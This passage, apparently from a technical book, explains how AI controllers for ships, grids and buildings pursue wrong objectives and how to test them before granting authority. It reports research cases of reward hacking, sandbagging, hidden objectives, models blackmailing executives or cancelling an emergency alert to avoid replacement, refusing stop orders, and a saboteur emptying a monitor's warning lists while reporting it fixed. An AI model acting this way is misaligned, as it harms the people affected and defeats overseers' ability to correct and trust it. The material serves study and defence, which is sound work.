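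Next, they compare the AI's estimate of the risk with the fleet's records. Ten ships that each run on one generator for 6,000 hours a year should have about six blackouts a year in total if the chance is 1 in 10,000 an hour, and probably none if it is 1 in a million. If the AI's estimate is wrong, correcting it should make the AI start the second generator.

If the estimate and the penalty are both right, the engineers need a voyage on which the stated objective and the suspected one lead to different choices. They could simulate a worn generator that burns so much fuel at high load that running two generators costs less than running one. An AI that minimises cost will run two, but an AI that learned to keep the number of running generators low will run one, even if it has shown that it can start another by promptly starting a replacement whenever one trips.

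| Fault | Score by the stated objective | What makes the AI run two in the channel | What it runs when two cost less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill fault | Poor | A better estimate of the risk | Two |
| Misstated objective | Good | A higher penalty | Two |
| Mislearned objective | Poor | Training on more varied voyages | One |

Ordinary software bugs can look like all of these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises engineers to suspect the simulator when a trained controller discovers something that should be impossible, and to check whether a simple scripted controller can do it too. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug of this kind in a hotel cooling project. In the project's first simulator, opening a cooling valve appeared to reduce energy use on 26 of 45 units, so a controller trained there to save cooling could have learned to waste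 it. The textbook also recommends recording the real result separately from the training score. Without that record, engineers cannot tell when the score is rising while the result gets worse.

### What each repair would fix

Raising the penalty to 5 million dollars would fix the AI's choice in the channel, but it could cost the owner more overall. Suppose each voyage has two hours in channels and 20 in open water, where a blackout would cost only 200,000 dollars because the ship can drift while the engineers restore power. Under the old penalty, the owner's expected loss is 420 × 2 = 840 dollars a voyage. Under the new one, the AI also runs two generators in open water, spending 80 dollars an hour to avoid an expected loss of 20 dollars an hour. This wastes an average of 60 × 20 = 1,200 dollars a voyage.

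An owner might still choose the higher penalty, because averages understate irreversible harms such as a ship running onto rocks. Two penalties, one for each kind of water, would be better. Neither approach helps much with a skill fault. For example, if the AI estimates the chance of a blackout at 1 in a million, it will run one generator unless the penalty exceeds 80 million dollars.

A rule that two generators must run in confined waters works against all three faults, provided that something other than the AI enforces it, because the rule doesn't depend on the penalty or the estimate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a simulated grid. Training penalises overloads and collapse, but a separate shield enforces the safety limits while the controller runs, so the controller doesn't have to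 learn them from its score.

The rule covers only the situations that were anticipated when it was written. It would not require starting a second generator in open water, even with a tanker half a mile away. It may also be impossible to follow, for instance when one generator is under repair, so the owner has to specify what should happen then. Calling the master before the ship enters the channel would be a sensible choice.

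The AI could also ask the master. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) develops algorithms that question a user to find out what she originally intended. On the ship, running one generator stops being worthwhile when a blackout would cost more than 80 × 10,000 = 800,000 dollars, so the AI only has to ask whether a blackout here would cost more than that. The master can answer at once without putting an exact figure on the cost, even in a place that nobody foresaw.

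The AI may not ask the question at all, because by its own figures one generator is clearly better. The owner should therefore have something outside those figures trigger the question, such as the ship entering a kind of water for which no officer has confirmed the penalty. An AI with a skill fault may also ask the wrong question. If it wrongly puts the risk at 1 in a million, it will ask the master whether a blackout would cost more than 80 million dollars. She will truthfully answer no, and the AI will run one generator with her apparent approval. The AI should therefore also show her its estimate of the risk.

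### Controllers that pursue a bad objective well

An early systematic study of misstated objectives used simulations. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained controllers for road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin doses and a video game. They gave the controllers nine deliberately flawed proxies and then measured the results by the true objective. The proxies had three kinds of flaw:

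- Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, like the penalty in the generator example.
- Some measured the wrong thing, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- One measured the right kind of thing in too small an area, by counting speeds only near a junction.

Results measured by the true objective got worse in five of the nine cases. In the best-known case, a controller drove a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway, and it was scored on the average speed of all vehicles. Controllers with small neural networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because many more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, but it also raised the average journey time, because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

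In four of the five cases, the harm appeared suddenly as the controllers became more capable. A supplier could therefore make an adequate proxy harmful by upgrading the controller, without changing the objective. In most of the cases, the proxy and the true objective also largely rose and fell together, so a good correlation in past data offers little protection. But four of the nine flawed proxies did no measurable harm, and Pan's team chose the flaws, so the share that caused harm is not an estimate of how often commercial products go wrong.

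The same problem appears in newer work on buildings, in an ordinary engineering task. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump. The controllers had to minimise energy use plus a penalty for each degree the temperature was outside the comfort range. When the penalty was low, the best-scoring choice was not to heat at all, which left the house about seven degrees outside that range on average over two weeks.

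Two of these controllers learned by trial and error, while a third used a model of the house to calculate a plan at each step. All three started heating only once the penalty was high enough, so a weakness in the learning method cannot explain the cold house. At the highest penalty in the main comparison, their energy use differed by at most 2%, whereas replacing the penalty with a strict limit raised energy use by 7% to 33%. A company buying such a controller should therefore ask about the penalties before the algorithm.

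*Counter-Dyna* (2026) presents slight comfort violations as a sign that its heating controller follows its objective very well, because the objective trades some discomfort for lower cost. This is a fair assessment of the controller's performance, but whether the objective is right depends on whether the people in the building would accept the trade.

For the hotel cooling system, Ali's team chose not to reward keeping energy use below a target, because the controller could earn that reward by keeping a cooling valve closed while guests got too hot. The team foresaw this because a closed valve is an easy trick to imagine. The stopped car on the slip road may not have been as easy to foresee.

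Designers of grid controllers also rely on proxies. According to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), common scores reward a wide margin between the power on each line and its limit, often with a large penalty if the grid collapses. These scores are sensible, but they don't measure how many customers lose power or for how long.

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, trained controllers on a simulated grid. Each run lasts up to one week, or 2,016 five-minute steps, and ends early if there is a blackout. Under a badly designed scoring rule, a controller could gain by causing a blackout. If it loses one point at each step and 100 points for a blackout (illustrative figures), it scores −2,016 by keeping the grid running all week and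 −101 by causing a blackout at the first step. Designers can avoid this by awarding a point for each step that the grid keeps running.

### Objectives stated in words

People give a language-model agent its objective in words, which can leave out as much as a formula can. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), Konjicija and Peleš asked agents built on four language models to reduce the cost of generation on a simulated 200-node grid by adjusting dispatch, which is how much each running generator produces. The request was a trick, because the dispatch was already the cheapest available.

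Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reported finding no saving. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed which generators were running and cut the cost by 37% and 35%, respectively. They could do this because the grid had a large amount of spare capacity running. Spare capacity protects a grid when a generator fails, so these two agents made much the same choice as the AI that ran one generator in the channel.

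Konjicija and Peleš suggest giving the agents more precise definitions of the technical terms, which treats the problem as a skill fault. But the request also put no value on spare capacity, so the objective was arguably misstated. Repeating the request with the definitions added would help to show whether skill was at fault. If the agents then left the generators running, they had misunderstood the word "dispatch" the first time.

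In another task, the agents had to find the most critical line failures. They ranked failures that raise costs above those that leave the grid with no workable solution, which could mean a blackout. Konjicija and Peleš think this happened because the request mentioned cost first. Every agent received the same wording, so confirming this would require a run with the order reversed. If they are right, a dispatcher could accidentally change an agent's priorities by rearranging a sentence.

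### Gaming the measurement

A controller can also raise its score by changing the measurement without changing what is being measured. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a simple simulated garden where a controller is supposed to water tomatoes. A sprinkler in one spot makes every tomato look watered, so a controller that goes there scores highly while the plants stay dry. In the video game Pan's team used, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Some controllers exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

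Suppose the ship's AI loses points for each low-voltage alarm. It can avoid the alarms by keeping the voltage up or, if it can write to the alarm settings, by lowering the threshold. The owner should keep the alarm settings out of the AI's reach and judge its work with instruments it can't influence. Ali and colleagues follow this principle in the hotel, where the system that estimates energy savings uses no signal from the controller.

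### When no plan satisfies every constraint

An agent that cannot find a plan within all its limits may loosen one of them, so dispatchers need to say in advance which limits it may relax. Zhang and colleagues point out that a controller solving a fixed problem is easier to catch breaking a limit, because the limits it is checked against haven't changed.

In the grid-planning software from Konjicija and Peleš, agents can change voltage limits and the ratings of power lines, and the software checks the resulting voltages against the changed limits. This is reasonable for a planning study, because engineers often want to know what would happen if a limit were different. If a company connected the same check to live equipment, the check could approve a plan that breaks the original limits. The company can avoid this by keeping the original limits in a file the agents cannot alter, and checking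 every plan against that file too.

Controllers that don't rewrite their problem can also face limits they cannot meet. In the Brussels simulation, the house had no cooling and a test could begin outside the comfort range, so no controller could stay within the range at every step. Liebeskind and colleagues had to implement the strict limit as a very large penalty, and all the strict controllers sometimes broke it. With a penalty, the size of each violation depends on numbers that an engineer chose, perhaps for other reasons. On a ship, the owner and master should agree beforehand which limit to relax first. During a power shortage, for example, cargo refrigeration should lose power before steering does.

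### Objectives learned in training

An AI can learn the wrong objective even when its designers reward the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a controller to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the controller still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level and often ignored the coin on the way. Reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin during training, so the controller could earn the reward by pursuing either.

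More often, a controller in new conditions just becomes worse at its job. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) explains that a learned model's performance can fall sharply in conditions its training data did not cover. If a learned traffic-signal controller faces a road closure that its training did not cover, and queues grow in every direction, it has probably lost skill. If it instead kept one road flowing perfectly while the others filled up, and did this at every unfamiliar junction, engineers should suspect that it had learned to favor that road.

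The distinction affects safety because a controller that has lost skill tends to make obvious mistakes, while one that has learned the wrong objective may still look confident and competent. An officer who judges such a controller by how smoothly it works will be slow to step in.

### Overseers who disagree

This section has so far treated the master as right and the penalty as wrong, but the owner may have chosen 50,000 dollars deliberately, because a blackout costs the company that much after insurance. The master is also counting the harm to the crew and the fishing boats. Neither has miscalculated, and the AI is serving the owner against the master, though both oversee it.

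Research on insulin doses shows the same conflict. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money, and used a medical measure of risk as the flawed proxy. Larger networks reduced the medical risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the same kind of simulated patient but takes health risk as the true objective and cost as the flawed proxy, so a controller that succeeds in one study could fail in the other.

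Better training cannot settle such a disagreement, because someone has to decide whose estimate counts. The master's overriding authority on safety already decides part of this, so the owner should let her see and change the penalties for anything that affects safety.

An AI that learns from officers' corrections can make the conflict harder to see. If one master always starts the second generator and her relief always stops it, the AI may learn to predict who is on duty and ignore the channel. Similarly, if an AI scores better with one generator and may choose whom to ask, it could send its questions to the office ashore, which usually agrees. The owner should name the person who answers each kind of question.

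### Language models and "Agentic Misalignment"

The most widely discussed evidence on language models is *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. They gave each model a harmless business goal and let it read and send emails by itself. They then gave it information showing that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

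In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, an executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert that could have saved him. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

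Lynch's team stressed how artificial the tests were. They had left the models few options other than failure or harm and had put the important facts close together, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, which suggests a mislearned objective. But the models had also been assigned a goal, and pursuing it could explain the behaviour. A model trained on a lot of fiction might also be continuing the story as a novelist would. The results don't settle which explanation is right.

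The scenarios in these tests have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. A refusal by a newer model is therefore only weak evidence of how it would behave in a situation nobody has written about.

In *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether models seek or hold on to power, some models refused a valid order to stop work because they considered it unverified. *SysAdmin* treats at least some of these refusals as a sign of self-preservation. They could also be errors of judgment, since a model should distrust orders from impostors and may misjudge which orders are genuine. Sending the same order through a channel the model trusts would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers could not do this during a run with the Claude models. Under either explanation, an owner should have a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent believing the order,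 such as a switch that cuts its access to the equipment.

### Whether the tests are too contrived

A grid operator could fairly object that these scenarios do not resemble any control room. The researchers chose the facts and removed the easy alternatives to misbehaving. Models can also recognise a test and act out the behaviour it seems designed to produce. A blackmail rate of 96% in such a scenario is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would disobey a dispatcher.

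The objection is right about the rates, but a contrived test can still show that a behaviour is possible, and a company needs to know that before it decides what an agent may access. Airlines similarly put crews through combinations of failures that hardly ever happen, to learn what a crew might do before it matters. The suggestion that models were only playing along also fits poorly with one result from Lynch's team. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

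Events have also weakened the objection. In 2026, AI developers and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had acted beyond their authorised scope on real systems. These reports show that a company has to enforce an agent's scope and can't assume the agent will stay within it. The reports alone don't establish that the agents had mislearned objectives, because any of the three faults can lead an agent to exceed its scope.

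### What has happened in operating infrastructure

No public source documents a mislearned objective in an AI running a ship, power grid, reactor, aircraft or spacecraft. The evidence for mislearned objectives comes from games, simulations and scenarios set in fictional companies. Misstated objectives are better documented because they occur in ordinary engineering projects, but the newer examples here also come from simulations or from designers who noticed the problem in advance.

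This absence is less reassuring than it seems, because few learned controllers have run real equipment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of learned building control were carried out in a real building. The hotel controller was connected to 104 cooling units in September 2026, but its advice only goes into a log. Some field results are encouraging. The 2026 survey also describes a learned controller that ran for a two-month cooling season and kept temperatures much closer to the target than the best rule-based controller, without using more energy.

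Investigators could also miss a mislearned objective. After a blackout in a channel, they would find one generator running and a controller that had not started another, and they might reasonably record poor performance in unusual conditions. To learn more, they would need to replay the event with the same software, the same inputs and the objective the engineers had stated. An owner who doesn't keep all three will be unable to tell a mislearned objective from poor performance, and may spend money on a better risk estimate when the problem was the penalty.

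## Testing the AI before giving it authority

Replaying an accident can tell an owner that a penalty was too low or a risk estimate wrong, but it costs much less to find out before the AI runs any equipment. The work usually goes in this order:

1. State what the AI must achieve, in which conditions and how reliably.
2. Set out the argument that it will do so, and list the evidence the argument needs.
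3. Test each part separately, such as the cameras, the route planner and the override.
4. Run the whole system in a simulator, with faults and bad weather.
5. Run the AI on the real ship in parallel with the officers, without letting it act.
6. Grant authority one step at a time.

### Stating the claim and arguing for it

Before engineers can test whether a navigation system is safe, they need to define "safe" for a specific version and set of conditions. For example, they could test whether version 4.2 passes too close to another vessel in no more than one encounter in 1,000 on the route between two named ports, with at least a mile of visibility and less than 35 knots of wind (illustrative figures).

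The owner also has to define what counts as an encounter. If the log lists only the vessels that the system detected, it will omit an unlit boat that the cameras missed, and the miss won't be counted as a failure. A separate source, such as an observer on the bridge or another radar, has to count the encounters.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the coastal cargo ship, it might divide the claim into four parts:

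- The cameras and radar detect other vessels early enough.
- The planner chooses a safe turn around the vessels they detect.
- An officer or a fallback state prevents harm when either of these fails.
- The version on the ship is the one that engineers tested.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that without version control, test results for one version of a model do not transfer to the next. The review also objects to safety cases that rest on test scores alone. Good scores give no assurance that a company will maintain its oversight or resist commercial pressure to weaken it.

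*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses two kinds of safety case for a language-model agent. An *inability* case is an argument that the agent could not cause the harm even if it tried, and a *control* case is an argument that safeguards would stop it. A grid company could make an inability case for an agent that can read measurements but has no connection to any switch. If the company later connects the agent to the switches, it needs a control case, which depends on the shield and the dispatchers. Both kinds have the considerable advantage that the company doesn't need to know the agent's real objective, which is hard to find out.

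### The MASS Code's five approval steps

In chapter 6 of the MASS Code, IMO gives a procedure that companies outside shipping could also adapt. It has five steps:

| Step | What the owner does | On the coastal cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Describes how the ship will operate, makes a first risk assessment and drafts the *approval basis*, the requirements the ship must meet | Proposes one officer and a navigation system on night watches |
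| 2. Preliminary design approval | Submits the full risk assessment, the task allocation summary and a test plan | Agrees with the flag state how many encounters to test, and in what weather |
| 3. Testing and simulation | Carries out the plan and reports the results | Tests the cameras, then the simulated ship, then the real one |
| 4. Final approval | Links each requirement to the evidence that the ship meets it | Submits the finished safety case |
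| 5. Operation | Keeps to any conditions of the approval | Begins regular watches |

The steps may overlap, and the owner may have to change the design after a bad result in step 3. The Code's standard is a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", but it gives no figure. The owner and the flag state have to agree on the criteria, so the owner should first find out how often officers on similar ships pass too close to other vessels, which few owners are likely to have counted.

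The test plan is the most useful document to copy. Under annex 1, it should cover high-risk functions, wrong or unexpected inputs (including their order and timing), the system's response to faults, and its fallback states. The tests should not create new hazards. Simulation may be part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests.

The owner can't finish full-scale tests until the ship sails, and can't get the final certificate until those tests are finished. Paragraph 5.5 allows the flag state to issue a *provisional certificate* for a stated period and area. The owner first has to test the individual systems, get any simulation results accepted, and update the design documents to match. Paragraph 6.4.3 also calls for extra protection during the full-scale tests. For example, the coastal ship might sail with two officers on each watch for six months, although the final design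 has one.

### Running the AI in parallel

The owner can spend the first part of that period running the AI in parallel. The navigation system receives the ship's live data and records every turn it would make, but it can't move the rudder because a cable is disconnected. The hotel cooling controller is at this stage, since its advice only goes into a log.

Engineers then look at the cases where the system and the officer chose differently. Sometimes the officer was right, sometimes the system was, and often both choices were acceptable. An experienced master should judge these cases without knowing who made which choice. The officer on watch should not see the system's proposals, because she may start to follow them, and the two will then agree more often without either having improved.

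Parallel running tests the AI on real inputs, which no simulator reproduces perfectly, but it can't show where the AI's decisions would have led. If the officer turns to port when the system would have turned to starboard, engineers have to simulate the starboard turn to see its outcome. Good officers also avoid trouble early, so the test will include few of the close encounters in which the system would matter most. A grid agent's orders have no effect during the test, so if it "opens" a line and the next measurement shows the line still carrying power, it may spend the rest of the run trying to explain the discrepancy.

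When the results are good enough, the owner can let the system act in daylight and open water with a veto for the officer, then at night, and then closer to shore. The Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto went through a similar process between its two inspections. Before each step begins, the owner should write down the condition for moving to the next one and how many failures would send the system back a step. Otherwise, after six months of spending, the owner will be tempted to accept almost any result. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should also take part in realistic tests before the ship is certified, since they will have to use the system.

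### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the system fails in a share *p* of encounters. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if engineers see no failures in *n* trials, they can be 95% confident that

failure rate ≤ 3/n

Supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. By the same calculation, the 30 successful takeover drills left room for a failure rate of nearly 10%.

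If the system fails once during testing, engineers need about 4,700 trials, rather than 3,000, to support the claim that it fails no more than once in 1,000 encounters. Suppliers will be tempted to fix the fault and restart the count, which is fair if the fix works. But a system that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials by luck. If the supplier submits five versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The owner should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

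A good system can also fail this test. One that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. An owner who sees one failure should find out what happened before rejecting the system.

### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in many industries express reliability using the *safety integrity levels* of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It has one scale for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use. The table shows the weakest performance each level allows and the result of applying the 3/n rule to it.

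| Level | Failures when needed, for rarely used functions | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequently used functions | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Collision avoidance should be rated by dangerous failures per hour. A supplier might instead cite the scale for failures per use, on which one failure in 1,000 meets level 3. At that rate, a ship with five encounters a day (an illustrative figure) would have one failure every 200 days, or about every 4,800 hours. If those failures are dangerous, the system fails about twenty times too often to meet level 1 on the hourly scale.

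Testing alone can't show that a system meets the higher levels on the second scale. Ten ships that each sail 6,000 hours a year would need five years to collect 300,000 hours, and 50 years to collect the 3 million needed for level 2. Companies do build systems to these levels, but they also rely on simple designs, separate channels and a strict development process. IEC 61508's numerical targets mainly concern random hardware faults. For software, the standard prescribes design and checking methods. Many of these assume that someone can read the rules the software follows, which nobody can do from a neural network's weights. IMO lists the standard as a reference for risk assessment and software but does not assign a level to any function.

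An owner can reduce the number of trials by pairing the AI with a separate safeguard and testing each one. If the AI fails in no more than one encounter in 100, and the safeguard fails in no more than one in 100 of those cases, both fail together in no more than one encounter in 10,000. Testing each layer takes 300 trials, so the owner needs 600 in total instead of 30,000. This holds only if the layers fail independently. An officer and a camera that both see badly in fog don't fail independently, so the owner would need separate trials in fog.

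### When the calculation does not hold

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble service, that each one is new, and that the AI stays the same.

**Easy trials.** Suppose one encounter in 100 involves an unlit boat. In 3,000 ordinary encounters, the system will meet about 30 unlit boats, and 30 clean trials only show that it misses no more than 10% of them. If it really misses one in 20, it has a 21% chance of passing all 30. It would also satisfy the original claim, because those misses add only one failure in 2,000 encounters overall. The owner therefore needs a separate claim for each rare and dangerous condition, with enough trials to support it. Most of those trials will have to use a simulator or hired boats, and the owner should check the simulator against real trials.

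A supplier might take 30 recorded encounters, make 100 versions of each by changing the other ship's speed half a knot at a time, and report 3,000 trials. If the system handles one version of an encounter correctly, it will probably handle the other 99 too, so the evidence may be worth little more than 30 trials. Thousands of images from one night's video have the same weakness. The owner should count the different nights, places and vessels.

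When a model changes, results from the earlier version are still some evidence about the new one, but the calculation based on 3,000 decisions no longer applies, and someone has to argue why the change didn't matter. Luo's team, for example, retrained its learned cooling controller every day. The controller made one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, so no version could have completed 3,000 decisions in service. Rerunning the old trials helps to find new faults, but passing them proves less if the supplier used them to improve the new version, because it may do well on those trials without doing as well in service. For an agent, a new tool or memory entry also counts as a change.

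### Searching for a hidden objective

All of these trials measure performance, so an AI with a mislearned objective may pass them all. Engineers can design a simulated voyage to distinguish the right objective from a wrong one only if they already suspect what the wrong one is. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether auditors can find an objective without being told what it is.

The best-known test of whether investigators can find an AI's hidden objective is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training. The model learned to do whatever it predicted the program would favour, and the group also trained it not to disclose this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams had access to the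 model's internals and training data, and found the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the data and tools for reading the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

That is discouraging for a shipowner or a grid company, which normally has only as much access to an AI it buys as the fourth team had. It could ask the supplier for access to the training data, or for an outside auditor who has it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method would work on a real product. The researchers planted the objective, partly by training the model on documents about the scoring flaws, so the training data contained evidence of it. There may be no such documents when an objective arises by accident. The teams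 weren't tested on a model without a planted objective, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would raise a false alarm.

Later studies filled some of these gaps, with mixed results. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agents on this puzzle, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

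*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging, which is hiding an ability during tests. Sandbagging could undermine an argument that a system is safe because it lacks an ability. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless but behaved oddly. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had accused all three harmless models and missed one sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, about as well as guessing would have done.

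Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer was enough to restore its full performance. This sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging. A company that needs to know only what an agent can do, not whether it was hiding anything, could still use this method before relying on an inability case. But these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to, and a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might be harder to restore.

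*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. These figures are generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. On the models trained most thoroughly to hide their behaviour, no tool improved the result by more than about two percentage points. Tools for reading a model's internal activity helped with some easier models but made the investigator slightly worse on harder ones. Success with one kind of model is therefore weak evidence that the same tools will work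 on another.

Auditors do better when a model isn't trying to hide its sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and added two harmless ones. When asked to repair a monitoring program that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher, given two hours to review the results, classified all five models correctly.

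The agent's summary pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples from the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. A company that gets a report of average scores from its supplier should therefore also ask for the ten worst cases and have someone read them.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which tests for a hidden behaviour by measuring how quickly a model learns it. The researchers gave models examples of a bad behaviour and trained only a small part of each model. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. One open model was known to falsely claim, in rare circumstances, that it had run computer code. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable numbers, the model reached 64% of the score it got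 when training could change all of them. For two behaviours it was not known to have, the figure was zero.

A grid company would want to know whether an agent might report a line-failure study that it never ran. An auditor using Kane and colleagues' method must think of this behaviour to test for it, but doesn't need to find the question that triggers it. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

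### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can tell when they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied also distinguish tests from real use internally. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness", though *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cautions that the term only means sensitivity to signs of a test and is not evidence of consciousness.

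A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or behave differently because of it. Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes behaviour. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often when it stated that it was in a test, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which such statements made little difference. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

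Treutlein and colleagues gave a model they had trained to be a saboteur an unauthorised order to release another model. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether the situation was real and noted that refusing in a test might earn trust it could use for sabotage later. It then refused. A score sheet would have recorded the refusal as good behaviour, though the case is weak evidence about ordinary models because this one was trained to sabotage.

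If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials show only how it behaves in tests. It may be more careful in a simulation than in real operation, or more reckless because it has worked out that nothing real can break. A grid company can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real shifts, with their typing errors, missing measurements and interruptions. It can also measure how easily models identify its tests, using software that Li and colleagues published partly for this purpose. Parallel running helps most because the inputs are real, though an agent might notice that its orders have no effect. None of these methods is certain to work, so the company should keep the shield and the limits on permissions even when the test results are excellent.

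A learned controller that only receives numbers from sensors is unlikely to reason about being tested. It can still depend on features of the simulator, such as noise-free radar signals, and then behave differently at sea.

### Who checks the evidence

For ships, the flag state or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society, issues the final certificate under paragraph 5.1.2. These societies have engineers who know ships well, and several have published rules for autonomous functions. But the owner pays the society and can move to another, so the society has some reason to be accommodating. Under paragraph 5.5.3, the flag state should issue the provisional certificate, although the model form has a space for an authorised organisation to sign. A state with little expertise in AI will probably rely on the society at both stages. In US nuclear power, the regulator's own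 staff review the application.

In the EU, developers of AI for critical infrastructure will mostly check their own compliance. Article 43 of the AI Act requires providers of the high-risk systems listed in point 2 of Annex III to follow a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity, with no outside body involved. If the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain other EU safety laws, the provider follows that product's procedure instead, which may involve an outside body.

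Self-assessment is reasonable in that the developer knows the system best and few outside bodies yet have the skills to judge it, but the developer also has the most to lose from a bad result. A grid company buying the system can ask for more than the Act requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggests terms that would also suit a purchase contract. Evaluators would get the same access as the developer's own senior staff doing similar work, and companies would rotate them to keep them from growing too close to the people they assess. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. The buyer should add a right to see failed trials and the results of earlier versions.

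There are few agreed standards for AI in safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A small neural network with a few numerical inputs might fall into the second class, but a language-model agent that controls switches would be hard to place in any class but the third.

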